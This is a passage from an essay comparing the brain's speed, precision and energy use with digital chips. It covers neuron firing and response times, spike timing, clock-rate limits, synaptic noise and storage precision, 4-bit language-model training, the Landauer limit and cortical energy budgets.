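Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, avoided this bias by working backwards from the cortex's energy supply. He estimated how much energy the cortex has left for spikes after its other uses, then divided that by the energy one spike takes and by the cortex's 19 billion neurons. This gave an average of 0.16 spikes per second per neuron, or about one every six seconds. When he changed five of his assumptions to fairly extreme values that all lowered the energy per spike, the average rose to only 0.94 spikes per second. AI Impacts also doubts that the average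 is much above 1 Hz, but its estimate relies on the same kind of energy calculation, so it is not independent confirmation.

Firing rates differ widely between neurons around this low average. Lennie counts 10 spikes in 200 milliseconds, a rate of 50 Hz, as a strong signal. At an average of 0.16 Hz, at most about 1 neuron in 312 could send such a signal at any moment, and only if all the others were silent.

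The gap between neurons and a 2 GHz chip thus depends heavily on which firing rate goes into the sum:

- With a maximum of 1,000 Hz, the factor is 2 million.
- With the usual 200 Hz, it is 10 million.
- With Lennie's average of 0.16 Hz, it is 12.5 billion.

The last figure does not measure speed. A neuron that fires once in six seconds does not take six seconds to respond to its inputs, any more than a smoke alarm that sounds once a year takes a year to detect smoke. To find out how fast the brain computes, we need to know how long a neuron takes to respond.

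### How long one neural step takes

When one neuron's spike helps trigger a spike in a second neuron, the time between the two spikes has three parts.

The signal first has to cross the synapse. The arriving spike lets calcium into the axon's ending. The calcium triggers the release of transmitter, which drifts across a narrow gap and opens channels on the other side. This took 0.46 milliseconds at the mossy fibre synapse. At a large synapse in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, *Plasticity-dependent, full detonation at hippocampal mossy fiber–CA3 pyramidal neuron synapses* gives an average of 1.06 milliseconds.

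The receiving neuron then has to reach its threshold, which usually takes longer. At the hippocampal synapse, the voltage took another 3.6 milliseconds to climb from 20 to 80 per cent of its peak, and a single input made the cell fire only 12 per cent of the time. That synapse is unusually strong, and most neurons have to add up several inputs that arrive close together before they fire.

How quickly the voltage can rise depends on the membrane's time constant τ, the product of its resistance and its capacitance. If a steady input would eventually raise the voltage by V, and the neuron fires when the voltage has risen by θ, then the time to threshold is

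t = τ × ln(V ÷ (V − θ)).

The time constant averaged 10 milliseconds in the human fast-spiking cells, while Mainen and Sejnowski (1995), in *Reliability of Spike Timing in Neocortical Neurons*, found 29.7 milliseconds in neurons from rat cortex. If the threshold is 20 millivolts above rest and the input is strong enough to raise the voltage by 40 millivolts, the human cells would take 7 milliseconds to fire and the rat neurons 21. Doubling the input cuts these times to about 3 and 9 milliseconds.

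The new spike then travels to the next synapse. Along a thin cortical axon, this adds about 1 millisecond if the synapse is 0.2 millimetres away and 5 milliseconds if it is 1 millimetre away.

A step between neighbouring neurons takes about 5 to 16 milliseconds: 0.5 to 1 for the synapse, 3 to 10 to reach threshold and 1 to 5 for conduction. People often use 10 milliseconds as a single estimate, and Bostrom's estimate of little more than a hundred sequential steps per second implies the same figure. This is reasonable for local steps in the cortex but too short for steps between distant regions, where conduction alone can take 20 milliseconds.

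It may also be too long for a large group of neurons that respond together. Constant background input keeps some of them just below threshold. Those neurons can fire within a millisecond or two of a new signal, so the group can react sooner than its average member.

Some neurons have much faster membranes. *Cellular and synaptic specializations for sub-millisecond precision in the mammalian auditory brainstem* (Keine and Englitz, 2025) lists time constants of 0.3 to 0.5 milliseconds for cells that compare sounds from the two ears and about 0.2 milliseconds for another type of auditory neuron. Their membranes are full of open channels, so charge drains quickly and an input fades almost as soon as it arrives. These cells also need much more current. Because their resistance is below 10 megohms, a steady 20-millivolt rise takes at least 2 nanoamperes, compared with 0.09 nanoamperes in the rat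 neurons that Mainen and Sejnowski studied, which had a resistance of about 222 megohms. Neurons can therefore work in steps much shorter than 10 milliseconds, but those in the cortex mostly don't.

### Why a firing rate is not a clock rate

A chip's clock rate limits how finely the chip can handle time. The circuit stores the same value whether a voltage settles early or late in a clock step. A neuron has no such clock, so a cell that fires 20 times a second can time each spike to within much less than a twentieth of a second.

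Mainen and Sejnowski measured how precisely cortical neurons time their spikes. In slices of rat cortex, they blocked the synapses with drugs so that other cells could not interfere, then injected current into one neuron at a time. In one set of trials they held the current constant for 0.9 seconds. The timing of the first spike varied across trials with a standard deviation of 0.62 milliseconds, but by the last spike this had grown to 31 milliseconds.

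In another set of trials they used a randomly fluctuating current, roughly like the combined input from many synapses, and repeated the same fluctuations 20 to 25 times. This time the spikes came at nearly the same moments in every repetition, throughout the trial. In the most reliable runs from each of ten cells, nearly all spikes fell into clusters with a standard deviation below 1 millisecond. These cells fired at only 14 to 24 Hz, so the gaps between spikes were about 40 to 70 times longer than the timing error.

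Constant current gives poor timing because the voltage creeps up to the threshold. A little noise then makes a large difference to when it crosses:

timing error ≈ voltage noise ÷ rate at which the voltage is rising.

If a neuron's voltage has 0.5 millivolts of noise and rises by 0.05 millivolts per millisecond, it crosses the firing threshold with a timing error of about 10 milliseconds. If it rises by 1 millivolt per millisecond, the error is half a millisecond. Under constant current, the errors add up because each interval starts from the previous spike. A fluctuating current resets the timing whenever it rises sharply.

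Spike timing became less precise when Mainen and Sejnowski smoothed the fluctuations so that they lasted up to 25 milliseconds. Sometimes a spike went missing or jumped by tens of milliseconds. A later study, *Multiple Spike Time Patterns Occur at Bifurcation Points of Membrane Potential Dynamics*, traced such jumps to particular input strengths at which a small change shifts the whole pattern of spikes.

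Blocking the synapses also removed what may be the largest source of timing error. *The Effect of Neural Noise on Spike Time Precision* measures the effect of each noise source separately in a computer model of a hippocampal neuron. Random neurotransmitter release at the synapses made spike times vary by 1 to 7 milliseconds, while random opening of membrane channels made them vary by at most 0.15 milliseconds. With all noise sources on, the average error was about 3 milliseconds. That is probably a better estimate for a working brain than Mainen and Sejnowski's figure, though it comes from one model of one cell type.

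At 20 Hz, the average gap between spikes is 50 milliseconds. With a timing error of 3 milliseconds, that gap contains about 17 distinguishable moments for the next spike, so the spike's timing could carry up to 4 bits. Researchers dispute whether the cortex uses this capacity. Delvendahl and Hallermann consider it well established that sensory signals and motor commands mostly use average firing rates, but they describe the question as open for the cortex. Mainen and Sejnowski claimed only that cortical neurons can time their spikes precisely.

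Animals locate sounds by differences in arrival time between the two ears that are far shorter than a spike. According to Keine and Englitz, the mammalian auditory system can detect a difference of 10 microseconds, about a hundredth of the length of an average spike.

Barn owls do about as well. Avinash Bala, Terry Takahashi and colleagues tested them by watching their pupils. An owl's pupil widens at a new sound and stops responding when the sound repeats from the same place, so a renewed response shows that the owl has noticed a change of position. The owls noticed horizontal shifts of about 3 degrees. Each degree changes the difference in arrival time between the ears by roughly 2.5 microseconds, so the owls were detecting changes of 7 or 8 microseconds.

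Individual neurons do not need to be this accurate. Cells in the brainstem fire most when spikes from both ears arrive together, and the brain can combine the responses of many such cells. If each cell's timing were off by 100 microseconds at random, the average of 100 independent cells would be off by only 10 microseconds. Keine and Englitz point out that the brain has to make these comparisons within a few synapses of the ear, because it cannot maintain microsecond accuracy for long. The owl shows how precise neural timing can be in a specialised circuit, but we can't infer from it how precise timing is in the cortex.

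### What sets a chip's clock rate

Each cycle of a chip's clock must be long enough for signals to settle in the slowest chain of gates between two sets of storage cells. If each gate takes 10 picoseconds and the longest chain has 20 gates, a cycle takes at least 200 picoseconds and the clock can run at up to 5 GHz. Designers can raise the clock rate by splitting the work into shorter chains, but each operation then takes more cycles, and every extra set of storage cells adds delay.

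Gates switch faster at a higher voltage because more current flows to charge the next gate. *Brain Efficiency* uses a common approximation in which the highest clock rate is proportional to (V − Vt)² ÷ V, where V is the supply voltage and Vt the threshold at which a transistor turns on. With a threshold of 0.5 volts, lowering the supply from 1 volt to 0.8 would cut the highest clock rate to 45 per cent of its original value. Cannell also applies the formula to the brain's voltages, about 70 millivolts with a threshold of 55, and finds that a digital circuit could still run at millions of steps per second. So low voltage alone does not explain why neurons are slow. Cannell's explanation is that running faster would use too much energy.

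Speed costs energy in chips too. To switch a wire on, a gate has to charge its capacitance C to the voltage V. The power supply delivers a charge of C × V at voltage V, which takes an energy of C × V². Half of this turns to heat while the wire charges and the other half when it discharges. If that happens f times a second, the power is

P = C × V² × f.

A chip that uses 100 watts for switching at 1 volt and 2 GHz therefore charges and discharges a total capacitance of 50 nanofarads in every step. At 4 GHz it would use 200 watts. If the higher speed also required 1.3 volts, it would use 338 watts, all of which would have to leave the chip as heat through a few square centimetres.

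### Why clock rates stopped rising

For about three decades, manufacturers raised clock rates without running into this problem, because they kept making transistors smaller. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM had worked out the rules in 1974. Suppose every length on the chip shrinks to 70 per cent, and the voltage with it. Capacitance also falls to 70 per cent, and the clock can run about 1.4 times faster. The power of each transistor then falls by half:

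0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4 ≈ 0.5.

Twice as many transistors now fit into the same area, so the heat from each square centimetre stays the same. Intel's 486 processor ran at 25 MHz in 1989, and its Pentium 4 reached 3.8 GHz in 2004, a doubling about every two years.

The voltage could not keep falling, because a transistor never turns off completely. To stay fast at a lower supply voltage, a transistor needs a lower threshold voltage, and the current that leaks through it when it is off grows exponentially as the threshold falls. At room temperature, cutting the leakage tenfold requires raising the threshold by at least 60 millivolts. This minimum follows from the thermal energy of electrons, so better manufacturing cannot lower it in ordinary transistors, and real ones need somewhat more. If a tenfold cut takes 80 millivolts, lowering the threshold by 100 millivolts increases the leakage about 18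 times.

By the mid-2000s, leakage accounted for a substantial part of a processor's power use, and supply voltages had levelled off at around 1 volt. At a fixed voltage, the next shrink multiplies each transistor's capacitance by 0.7 and its clock rate by 1.4, so each transistor uses about as much power as before (0.7 × 1.4 ≈ 1). Twice as many transistors fit in the same area, so the heat per square centimetre doubles. Intel cancelled a planned 4 GHz Pentium 4 in 2004, and the industry began putting several cores on each chip while keeping clock rates roughly the same.

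Clock rates have risen only slightly since. AMD lists a base clock of 4.3 GHz for the Ryzen 9 9950X3D, a desktop processor from 2025, and a maximum of 5.7 GHz, which is 1.5 times the rate of the Pentium 4 from 21 years earlier. Chips for AI run more slowly. AMD lists a peak of 2.4 GHz for its 2025 MI355X accelerator, and Nvidia lists 2.41 GHz for the GeForce RTX 5090, a 2025 graphics card that people also use to run AI models.

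Chip designers choose these slower clocks to save power. A lower clock rate allows a lower voltage, so two arithmetic units at half speed do the same amount of work as one at full speed but use less power. The RTX 5090 has 21,760 units that can each multiply and add once per clock step, or about 52 trillion times a second in total. Since the mid-2000s, most of the growth in computing power has come from running more units in parallel. Bostrom's figure of 2 GHz was reasonable in 2014 and still is for AI hardware.

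### Transistors switch faster than the clock

A chip's transistors can switch much faster than its clock ticks. During one cycle of a 5 GHz clock, a signal may pass through 20 gates in sequence, each switching in about 10 picoseconds. Outside digital chips, engineers have built indium phosphide transistors that can amplify signals at a trillion cycles per second.

A neuron, for its part, does much more in its 10 milliseconds than a chip does in one clock step. A rough imitation of a neuron with 2,000 synapses would multiply each input by the strength of its synapse and add up the results. With enough arithmetic units, a chip could do all the multiplications at once and then add the products in pairs, which takes 11 rounds. If each multiplication or addition takes 4 clock steps, the total is 48 steps, or 24 nanoseconds at 2 GHz:

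10 ms ÷ 24 ns ≈ 400,000.

At about 20 gates per clock step, those 48 steps contain roughly a thousand switchings in sequence. Yudkowsky and Soares allowed for about the same number but arrived at a factor of only 10,000, mainly because they treated each switching as taking a whole clock step. On these assumptions, their figure is too low by a factor of about 20 to 40, as long as all 2,000 inputs and synaptic strengths are already next to the arithmetic units. A real chip would usually have to fetch many of them from memory first.

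## How precise synapses are, and how much precision computing needs

The random release of transmitter, the largest source of timing error in the hippocampal model, also makes the size of a neuron's response vary from one spike to the next. A synapse may respond to only three of ten identical spikes, while a chip gets the same product every time it multiplies the same two numbers.

### How a synapse passes on a spike

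An axon's ending stores its transmitter in vesicles, tiny bubbles of membrane that each hold thousands of molecules. A few vesicles are docked at the membrane facing the next neuron. A spike lets calcium into the ending, and if enough of it reaches a docked vesicle, the vesicle fuses with the membrane and empties into the gap between the neurons. The transmitter then binds to receptors on the next neuron. Many of these receptors are channels that open when the transmitter binds.

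A synapse works with small numbers of vesicles and receptors, so chance has a large effect. *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (Bartol, Bromer and colleagues, 2015) lists ten sources of variation, starting with the low chance that a spike releases anything. When a vesicle does open, the response depends on how close it is to the receptors and on which of them happen to open. A synapse may have only 2 to 20 NMDA receptors, an important type, and only a few of those conduct at any moment. A burst of recent spikes can also raise the release probability for a while and then lower it.

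### The quantal model

In the 1950s, José del Castillo and Bernard Katz found that a frog's muscle responds to its nerve in multiples of a basic unit, or quantum, which turned out to be the effect of one vesicle. Their model describes a synapse with three numbers:

- n is the number of release sites, each of which releases at most one vesicle per spike.
- p is the probability that a site releases its vesicle.
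- q is the size of the response to one vesicle.

The average response is npq. Each site adds q with probability p and nothing otherwise, which gives it a variance of p(1 − p)q². If the sites act independently, their variances add up, and the standard deviation of the whole response is q√(np(1 − p)). Dividing this by the average gives the relative noise:

relative noise = √((1 − p) ÷ (np)).

The response size q cancels out, so a larger response to each vesicle makes a synapse stronger but no more reliable.

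Bartol and colleagues use values of p from 0.1 to 0.5 in their calculations. At a synapse with one release site and p = 0.3, seven spikes in ten have no effect, and the relative noise is √(0.7 ÷ 0.3), or about 1.5 times the average response. The real figure would be a little higher because q also varies. If q varied by 30 per cent, for example, the noise would rise from 1.53 to 1.62 times the average, so failed releases would still cause most of the noise.

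Chemical synapses can be much more reliable than this. With ten release sites and a release probability of 0.9, the noise falls to 11 per cent. Small synapses may fail so often partly because failures save energy.

### What averaging costs

Averaging the responses of N independent synapses divides the noise by √N, so 100 synapses with one site and p = 0.3 bring it down from 153 per cent to 15. Halving the noise again takes 400. Each extra bit of precision means distinguishing twice as many levels, which requires half the noise and therefore four times as many synapses. To bring the noise down to one part in 2^b, the number needed is

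N = 4^b × (1 − p) ÷ (np).

| Precision | Noise relative to the average | Synapses needed (n = 1, p = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 6.3% | 600 |
| 5 bits | 3.1% | 2,400 |
| 8 bits | 0.4% | 150,000 |
| 16 bits | 0.0015% | 10 billion |

Averaging over time is just as inefficient. A single synapse would need about 150,000 spikes to convey one number with 8-bit precision, which would take more than four hours at 10 spikes per second.

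This is what it takes to send a single number accurately, but neurons mostly add up many different numbers. If all 2,000 synapses of a typical neuron received a spike at the same moment, the noise in their total would be only 3.4 per cent, or nearly 5 bits of precision, even though each synapse carried a different signal. The total is less precise when large inputs nearly cancel. Suppose 1,000 synapses push the voltage up and 900 equally strong ones push it down. The difference equals the input from 100 synapses, but all 1,900 contribute noise, which comes to 67 per cent of that difference.

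Averaging also requires the errors to be independent. If the errors at every pair of synapses had a correlation of 1 per cent, the noise could not fall below about 15 per cent, however many synapses the brain averaged.

In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell calculates that an 8-bit analog multiplication needs about 100,000 charge carriers, and points out that about this many ions cross the receiving membrane during a typical transmission. But the ions do not cross independently, because they all depend on the release of one or a few vesicles. If no vesicle opens, none of them cross, so the number of ions alone can't give a single transmission 8-bit precision.

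### How finely a synapse sets its strength

The precision of a synapse's strength, meaning its average effect, is separate from the reliability of each transmission. A synapse might hold its average effect at a precise value while its response to each spike varies widely, just as a weighted coin can land heads 30 per cent of the time in the long run although each toss gives only heads or tails. Learning changes these strengths, so their precision limits how much a synapse can remember.

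Bartol and colleagues found a way to estimate this precision from anatomy. Many synapses sit on spines, small knobs on the dendrites, the branches through which a neuron receives its inputs. How strong a synapse becomes depends on the activity of the two neurons it connects. Occasionally one axon makes two synapses on the same dendrite, so both have received the same spikes and been exposed to much the same activity in the receiving neuron. If learning sets strengths precisely, the two synapses should be equally strong, and any difference between them shows how imprecise learning is.

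The researchers reconstructed a 6 by 6 by 5 micrometre block of rat hippocampus from electron microscope images of thin slices. It contained 287 complete spines. They found 10 suitable pairs in this block and 7 more in tissue from two other rats, after leaving out an unusual group of three synapses that shared one swelling of the axon. For each pair, they compared the volumes of the two spine heads. The standard deviation within a typical pair was 8.3 per cent of its average volume. For pairs in which one axon contacted two different dendrites, it was 39 per cent, and those spines were no more alike than spines picked at random.

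The largest heads had about 60 times the volume of the smallest. Bartol and colleagues counted two sizes as distinct if an ideal observer could tell them apart 69 per cent of the time, which requires each size to be about 17 per cent larger than the one below it. The number of sizes that fit into the range is then

ln 60 ÷ ln 1.17 ≈ 26,

and 26 sizes correspond to log₂ 26, or 4.7 bits. Raising the threshold to 76 per cent lowers the count only to 23 sizes, or 4.5 bits.

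Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, reanalysed the first rat's tissue with a different method. They used only its 10 pairs, which typically differed by 12 per cent within a pair. They then sorted 288 spines by size, starting a new bin whenever a spine differed from the smallest one in the current bin by more than that typical difference. This gave 24 sizes, with a standard error of 5.4. If all the sizes were equally common, they would correspond to 4.59 bits. Some are more common than others, so the figure is 4.1 bits.

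The new method is less sensitive to extreme values. Adding one very large spine from an older study raises its count from 24 to 25, but raises the 2015 method's count to 39.

Both estimates use the same tissue and only a handful of pairs, so their agreement is not an independent replication. Still, a large error in the number of sizes changes the number of bits only slightly. With a typical difference of 12 per cent, the 2015 formula gives 19 sizes instead of 26, or 4.2 bits instead of 4.7. Four to five bits is a reasonable estimate for these synapses, though Samavat and colleagues note that the number of distinguishable strengths varies between brain regions and with a synapse's history.

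### What size shows about strength

Neither group measured the electrical strength of the synapses it compared. Both relied on earlier findings that larger spine heads have more receptors, face more docked vesicles and belong to stronger synapses with higher release probabilities. Size and strength can correlate strongly across a 60-fold range even if two synapses of the same size differ noticeably in strength. Bartol and colleagues mention earlier recordings from the neocortex in which contacts between the same two neurons had similar release probabilities, but these varied about ten times as much as the spine sizes in their own study. Strength may therefore be considerably less precise than size, though a synapse could also store information in chemical changes that don't affect its size.

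A precise strength is also hard for the rest of the brain to read. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* points out that counting a synapse's possible states gives an upper limit on what it can store. An ideal observer inspecting the synapse directly could reach that limit, but a network has to retrieve the information through spikes. If two synapses with p = 0.3 differ in strength by 17 per cent, the noise in their average responses falls to the size of that difference after about 80 spikes. At Lennie's average rate of 0.16 spikes per second, that would take more than eight minutes. Many synapses acting together can influence a neuron much sooner, but the neuron then responds to their total rather than to any one strength.

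Setting a strength precisely also takes time, because the synapse has to average over noisy events. Bartol and colleagues calculated how many spikes this would take to match the precision they had found in spine sizes, if random release were the only source of noise. A synapse would need 145 spikes at a release probability of 0.5, and 1,306 at 0.1. That takes 2.4 to 22 minutes at one spike per second, or 15 minutes to 2.3 hours at Lennie's rate. CaMKII, an enzyme in the spine, adds up calcium signals over minutes to hours, which gives the synapse a plausible way to do this averaging.

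### What digital formats represent

A digital chip can gain precision with much less extra hardware than averaging needs. It represents each bit as a high or low voltage, and every gate restores the voltage to one of those two levels, so small disturbances do not build up. More bits need more wires and transistors. A simple multiplier for two b-bit numbers forms b × b one-bit products, so going from 8 bits to 16 makes it about four times larger. Gaining the same precision by averaging noisy parts would take 65,536 times as many parts. Below about 8 bits, according to Cannell, analog multiplication can take fewer resources than digital.

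Most numbers in scientific computing and AI use a floating-point format, which works like scientific notation. One bit gives the sign, some bits give an exponent that sets the scale, and the rest, called the mantissa, give the digits. More exponent bits widen the range of sizes, and more mantissa bits reduce the gaps between neighbouring values.

| Format | Exponent and mantissa bits | Largest value | Gap to the next value above 1 |
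|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit (FP32) | 8 and 23 | 3.4×10^38 | 0.00001% |
| 16-bit (FP16) | 5 and 10 | 65,504 | 0.1% |
| 16-bit (BF16) | 8 and 7 | 3.4×10^38 | 0.8% |
| 8-bit (E4M3) | 4 and 3 | 448 | 12.5% |
| 4-bit (E2M1) | 2 and 1 | 6 | 50% |

The 4-bit format can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives. The 17 per cent steps between distinguishable spine sizes are smaller than the gaps between values in this format, but larger than those in the 8-bit format. An FP32 number has 24 significant bits. Matching that precision by averaging synapses with a release probability of 0.3 would take about 660 trillion of them, nearly four times as many as the brain has.

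### Training networks with 4-bit numbers

An artificial neural network stores what it has learned in weights, numbers that play roughly the role of synaptic strengths. To train a language model, a computer feeds it text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. The computer then works out the gradient, which is how much the loss would change with a small change in each weight, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. Most of the computation is multiplying large tables of numbers, which is faster when each number uses fewer bits.

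Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 small language models to see how precision affects the loss. They found that lower precision acts much like having fewer weights. A network with N weights that uses P-bit numbers throughout performs like a full-precision network with

N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))³

weights, where γ is a constant fitted to the data. The cube is there because rounding affects the weights, the values that pass between layers and the stored values that the network uses to look back at earlier text. The expression levels off as P grows, so the sixteenth bit adds very little, while the cost of computing rises roughly in proportion to P. They estimated that 7 or 8 bits gave the best results for a given amount of computing, and that below 4 bits a network would need more than four times as many weights to compensate.

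These figures came from models with at most 1.7 billion weights, and better rounding methods have since lowered the estimate. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) puts the best trade-off at 4 to 8 bits, while *QuEST* (2025) puts it at about 4 bits and reports stable training even with 1-bit weights. The best precision therefore depends partly on the rounding method and is not a fixed requirement of learning.

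NVIDIA tested 4-bit training on a much larger scale in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025). In the NVFP4 format, each group of 16 numbers shares an 8-bit factor that scales the 4-bit values to fit the group, so each number takes about 4.5 bits to store, close to the estimates for synapses. The researchers trained a model with 12 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens in this format, and another with 8-bit numbers for comparison. The 4-bit model's loss stayed within 1 per cent of the 8-bit model's for most of the run and ended slightly more than 1.5 per cent worse. On a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the 4-bit model scored 62.58 per cent and the 8-bit model 62.62. On coding it scored 56.7 against 59.5, a difference the researchers suspect is partly noise in the tests.

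Closing a gap of 1.5 per cent in loss can take much more training data. In a separate comparison, the same team trained smaller models in NVFP4 and in a coarser 4-bit format. With NVFP4, loss ended about 1.5 per cent higher than in 16-bit training, and with the coarser format about 2.5 per cent higher. The coarser format needed 36 per cent more training data to match the loss reached with NVFP4.

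The gap between 4-bit and 16-bit training has not widened with scale. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a model with 550 billion weights that NVIDIA trained on 20 trillion tokens, mostly with 4-bit multiplications. To estimate how much the lower precision hurt the model, the researchers copied it at three points during training and continued training each copy in 16-bit precision. The 4-bit model's loss was on average less than 0.4 per cent worse than that of the copies. This is an indirect test, because NVIDIA did not train a model of this size in 16-bit precision from the start. Most of the large-scale evidence also comes from researchers at NVIDIA, which sells the chips that make 4-bit arithmetic fast.

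Running a trained network at low precision also seems to do little harm to its performance. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA compares 16-bit and 4-bit versions of the same trained model. Both solved 52.2 per cent of the problems in a well-known programming test. On difficult science questions, the 4-bit version scored 75.4 per cent and the 16-bit version 76.5, and on some other tests the 4-bit version did slightly better. But Kumar and colleagues found that rounding a model only after training does more damage the more data the model has learned from. They suggest that a model trained on more data packs more information into each weight, so rounding destroys more of it.

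### Where higher precision remains

None of the large 4-bit training runs uses 4-bit numbers for everything. NVIDIA's researchers keep the master weights, the copy that training updates, in FP32 because each update is tiny. Suppose a weight of 1 should grow by 0.001 at every step. The next 4-bit value above 1 is 1.5, so rounding to the nearest 4-bit value would return the weight to 1 every time. In FP32 the updates add up, and after about 250 steps the master weight passes 1.25 and its 4-bit copy switches to 1.5.

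Long sums have a similar problem. In BF16, neighbouring values just above 256 are 2 apart, so a computer that keeps adding 1 to a running total gets stuck at 256. Chips that multiply 4-bit numbers therefore add up the products in higher precision and produce the final sum in FP32.

The gradients also pass through 4-bit multiplications, but rounding to the nearest value would push many of them in the same direction. The researchers instead use stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random with probabilities that make the average correct. For example, 2.25 becomes 3 a quarter of the time and 2 otherwise. A synapse that releases a vesicle on 30 per cent of spikes does much the same thing, since its all-or-nothing releases average out to an intermediate value. In NVIDIA's experiments, stochastic rounding was essential for the gradients but harmful when the network was making predictions,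 because it increased the error in each value.

Some whole layers also stay in higher precision. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, training broke down when every layer used 4-bit multiplication, because of the last few layers. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports that rounding one kind of layer elsewhere in the network to 4 bits turned up to 40 per cent of its values into zeros. Rounding also affects the gradients a network learns from. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), a smaller model trained in 4 bits had about three times as many zero gradients as an identical one trained in 16 bits.

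Even with better rounding, some layers still need more than 4 bits. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) combined the best available methods and applied them to every layer of a model with 8 billion weights. Training went well at first but broke down after 300 billion tokens. When they kept the last 15 per cent of the network in 16 bits, the model completed a run of 1 trillion tokens with a loss less than 1.2 per cent higher than with 16-bit training.

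A newer run suggests that the exceptions depend on the network's design. The model in *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) trained on about 4.5 trillion tokens with no exemption for its first or last layers, before its developers switched to 16 bits for the rest of the run. Its architecture normalises values inside the network, which may make them easier to round. The developers still kept the master weights and accumulated gradients in FP32.

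### What this implies about synapses

The 4-bit results are mainly evidence about how finely a learning system needs to store its connection strengths. They don't show that it can tolerate transmission as unreliable as a synapse's. Rounding to the nearest 4-bit value changes all but the smallest numbers by at most 20 per cent, and a given number always changes by the same amount. A synapse with p = 0.3 has noise of 153 per cent, and the error differs from spike to spike.

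A closer comparison is dropout, a training method that switches off a random selection of a network's units at each step. Many networks learn better with dropout because they cannot depend too heavily on any one unit, and Bartol and colleagues suggest that unreliable synapses might have a similar benefit. If each unit stays on with probability p, its relative noise is √((1 − p) ÷ p), the same as in the quantal model with one release site. Engineers have often used p = 0.5, which gives noise of 100 per cent. However, engineers normally turn dropout off after training, while synapses remain unreliable.

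The need for precise master weights is a stronger reason to doubt that coarse synapses could learn well, because nobody has found an equivalent of FP32 weights in the brain. Slow chemical averaging, such as CaMKII's, might partly fill that role. A synapse could also do without a finer copy by changing rarely and at random. In the earlier example, a 1 in 500 chance of moving from 1 to 1.5 at each step gives the right average growth of 0.001 per step, though with much more noise.

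Coarse synapses can store about as much information as precise ones. Barrett and van Rossum (2008), in *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses*, calculated how much information synapses with a limited number of states can hold under the best learning rules. Storage was similar to that of synapses with continuous, unlimited strengths as long as each neuron had fewer than a certain number of synapses, a limit comparable to the numbers found in biology.

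Engineers now accept 4-bit arithmetic for most of the work in training large networks because the savings outweigh a small loss of quality. If synapses store 4 to 5 bits, we can't judge from their low precision alone how well the brain learns, because both good and poor learning methods can use coarse numbers.

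## What speed and precision cost in energy

Slow axons and low-precision synapses save energy, much as 4-bit arithmetic does in a chip. To judge how efficiently the brain uses energy, we also need to know the minimum energy its work requires. Yudkowsky's and Cannell's estimates of that minimum differ by a factor of about 50,000.

### The Landauer limit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing information has to produce heat. Suppose a memory cell holds either 0 or 1, and a circuit resets it to 0 whatever it held before. Two possible starting states have become one. Physics does not let two different states of the world merge completely, so the lost difference has to reappear in the random motion of the surroundings. The least heat this can involve is

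E = kT ln 2,

where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, the limit is

1.38×10^-23 × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3×10^-21 joules,

or about 0.0185 electronvolts (eV, the energy an electron gains from one volt). For comparison, a molecule of ATP, which carries energy around the cell, releases roughly 8×10^-20 joules when the cell breaks it down. That would pay for about 28 erasures.

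The limit applies only to erasure. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a machine that adds two 8-bit numbers, keeps an 8-bit sum and discards the originals. It turns 16 bits into 8, so it must release heat for the 8 bits it erases. A machine that kept enough information to run the addition backwards would have no minimum amount of heat to release. Moving a bit requires no minimum energy either. The post's example is a hard drive drifting through space, which carries its data any distance without using energy.

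Cooling a computer lowers the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, but it doesn't lower the total energy required, because even a perfect refrigerator uses exactly the energy saved to pump the heat back up to room temperature. The minimum also assumes slow erasure, so a device that erases quickly has to use more.

At 20 watts, the brain could erase at most about 7×10^21 bits per second. Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy uses this kind of calculation to set an upper limit on the computing power needed to match a brain. But converting a number of erasures into a number of useful operations requires some idea of what the brain computes. The physicist David Wolpert says in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020) that we are "basically clueless" about that.

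### Where the brain's energy goes

The human brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's weight and uses about 20 per cent of its energy at rest. Glucose supplies this energy at a rate of roughly 20 watts, and about half of it ends up in ATP. Most of the ATP powers pumps in the cell membrane, which move three sodium ions out and two potassium ions in for every molecule of ATP. A spike itself uses no ATP because the ions flow by themselves, but the cell then uses ATP to pump them back.

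Attwell and Laughlin (2001), in *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, estimated the energy used for signalling in the rat's cortex by counting ions. A typical neuron there has about 4 centimetres of axon, 0.3 micrometres thick. Raising the axon's voltage by 100 millivolts takes 236 million sodium ions, and the rest of the cell brings the total to 288 million. They multiplied this by four because, in the squid's axon, much of the incoming sodium only cancels potassium flowing out. Pumping three sodium ions back out takes one ATP molecule, which gives 384 million ATP molecules per spike.

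The spike then releases about 2,000 vesicles of transmitter at the neuron's synapses. Each vesicle requires 164,000 ATP molecules, mostly to pump out the ions that enter the receiving neuron. This brings the total for one spike to about 710 million ATP molecules.

Squid neurons turned out to be a poor guide to how much energy mammalian neurons use to spike. Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012), in *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*, used newer recordings showing that spikes in the cortex let in only 24 per cent more sodium than the minimum needed. This correction shifts much of the estimated energy use from spikes to synapses.

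| Use of signalling energy in the cortex | 2001 budget | 2012 budget |
|---|---|---|
| Currents into receiving neurons | 34% | 50% |
| Spikes | 47% | 21% |
| Resting voltage | 13% | 20% |
| Releasing transmitter | 3% | 5% |
| Recycling transmitter | 3% | 4% |

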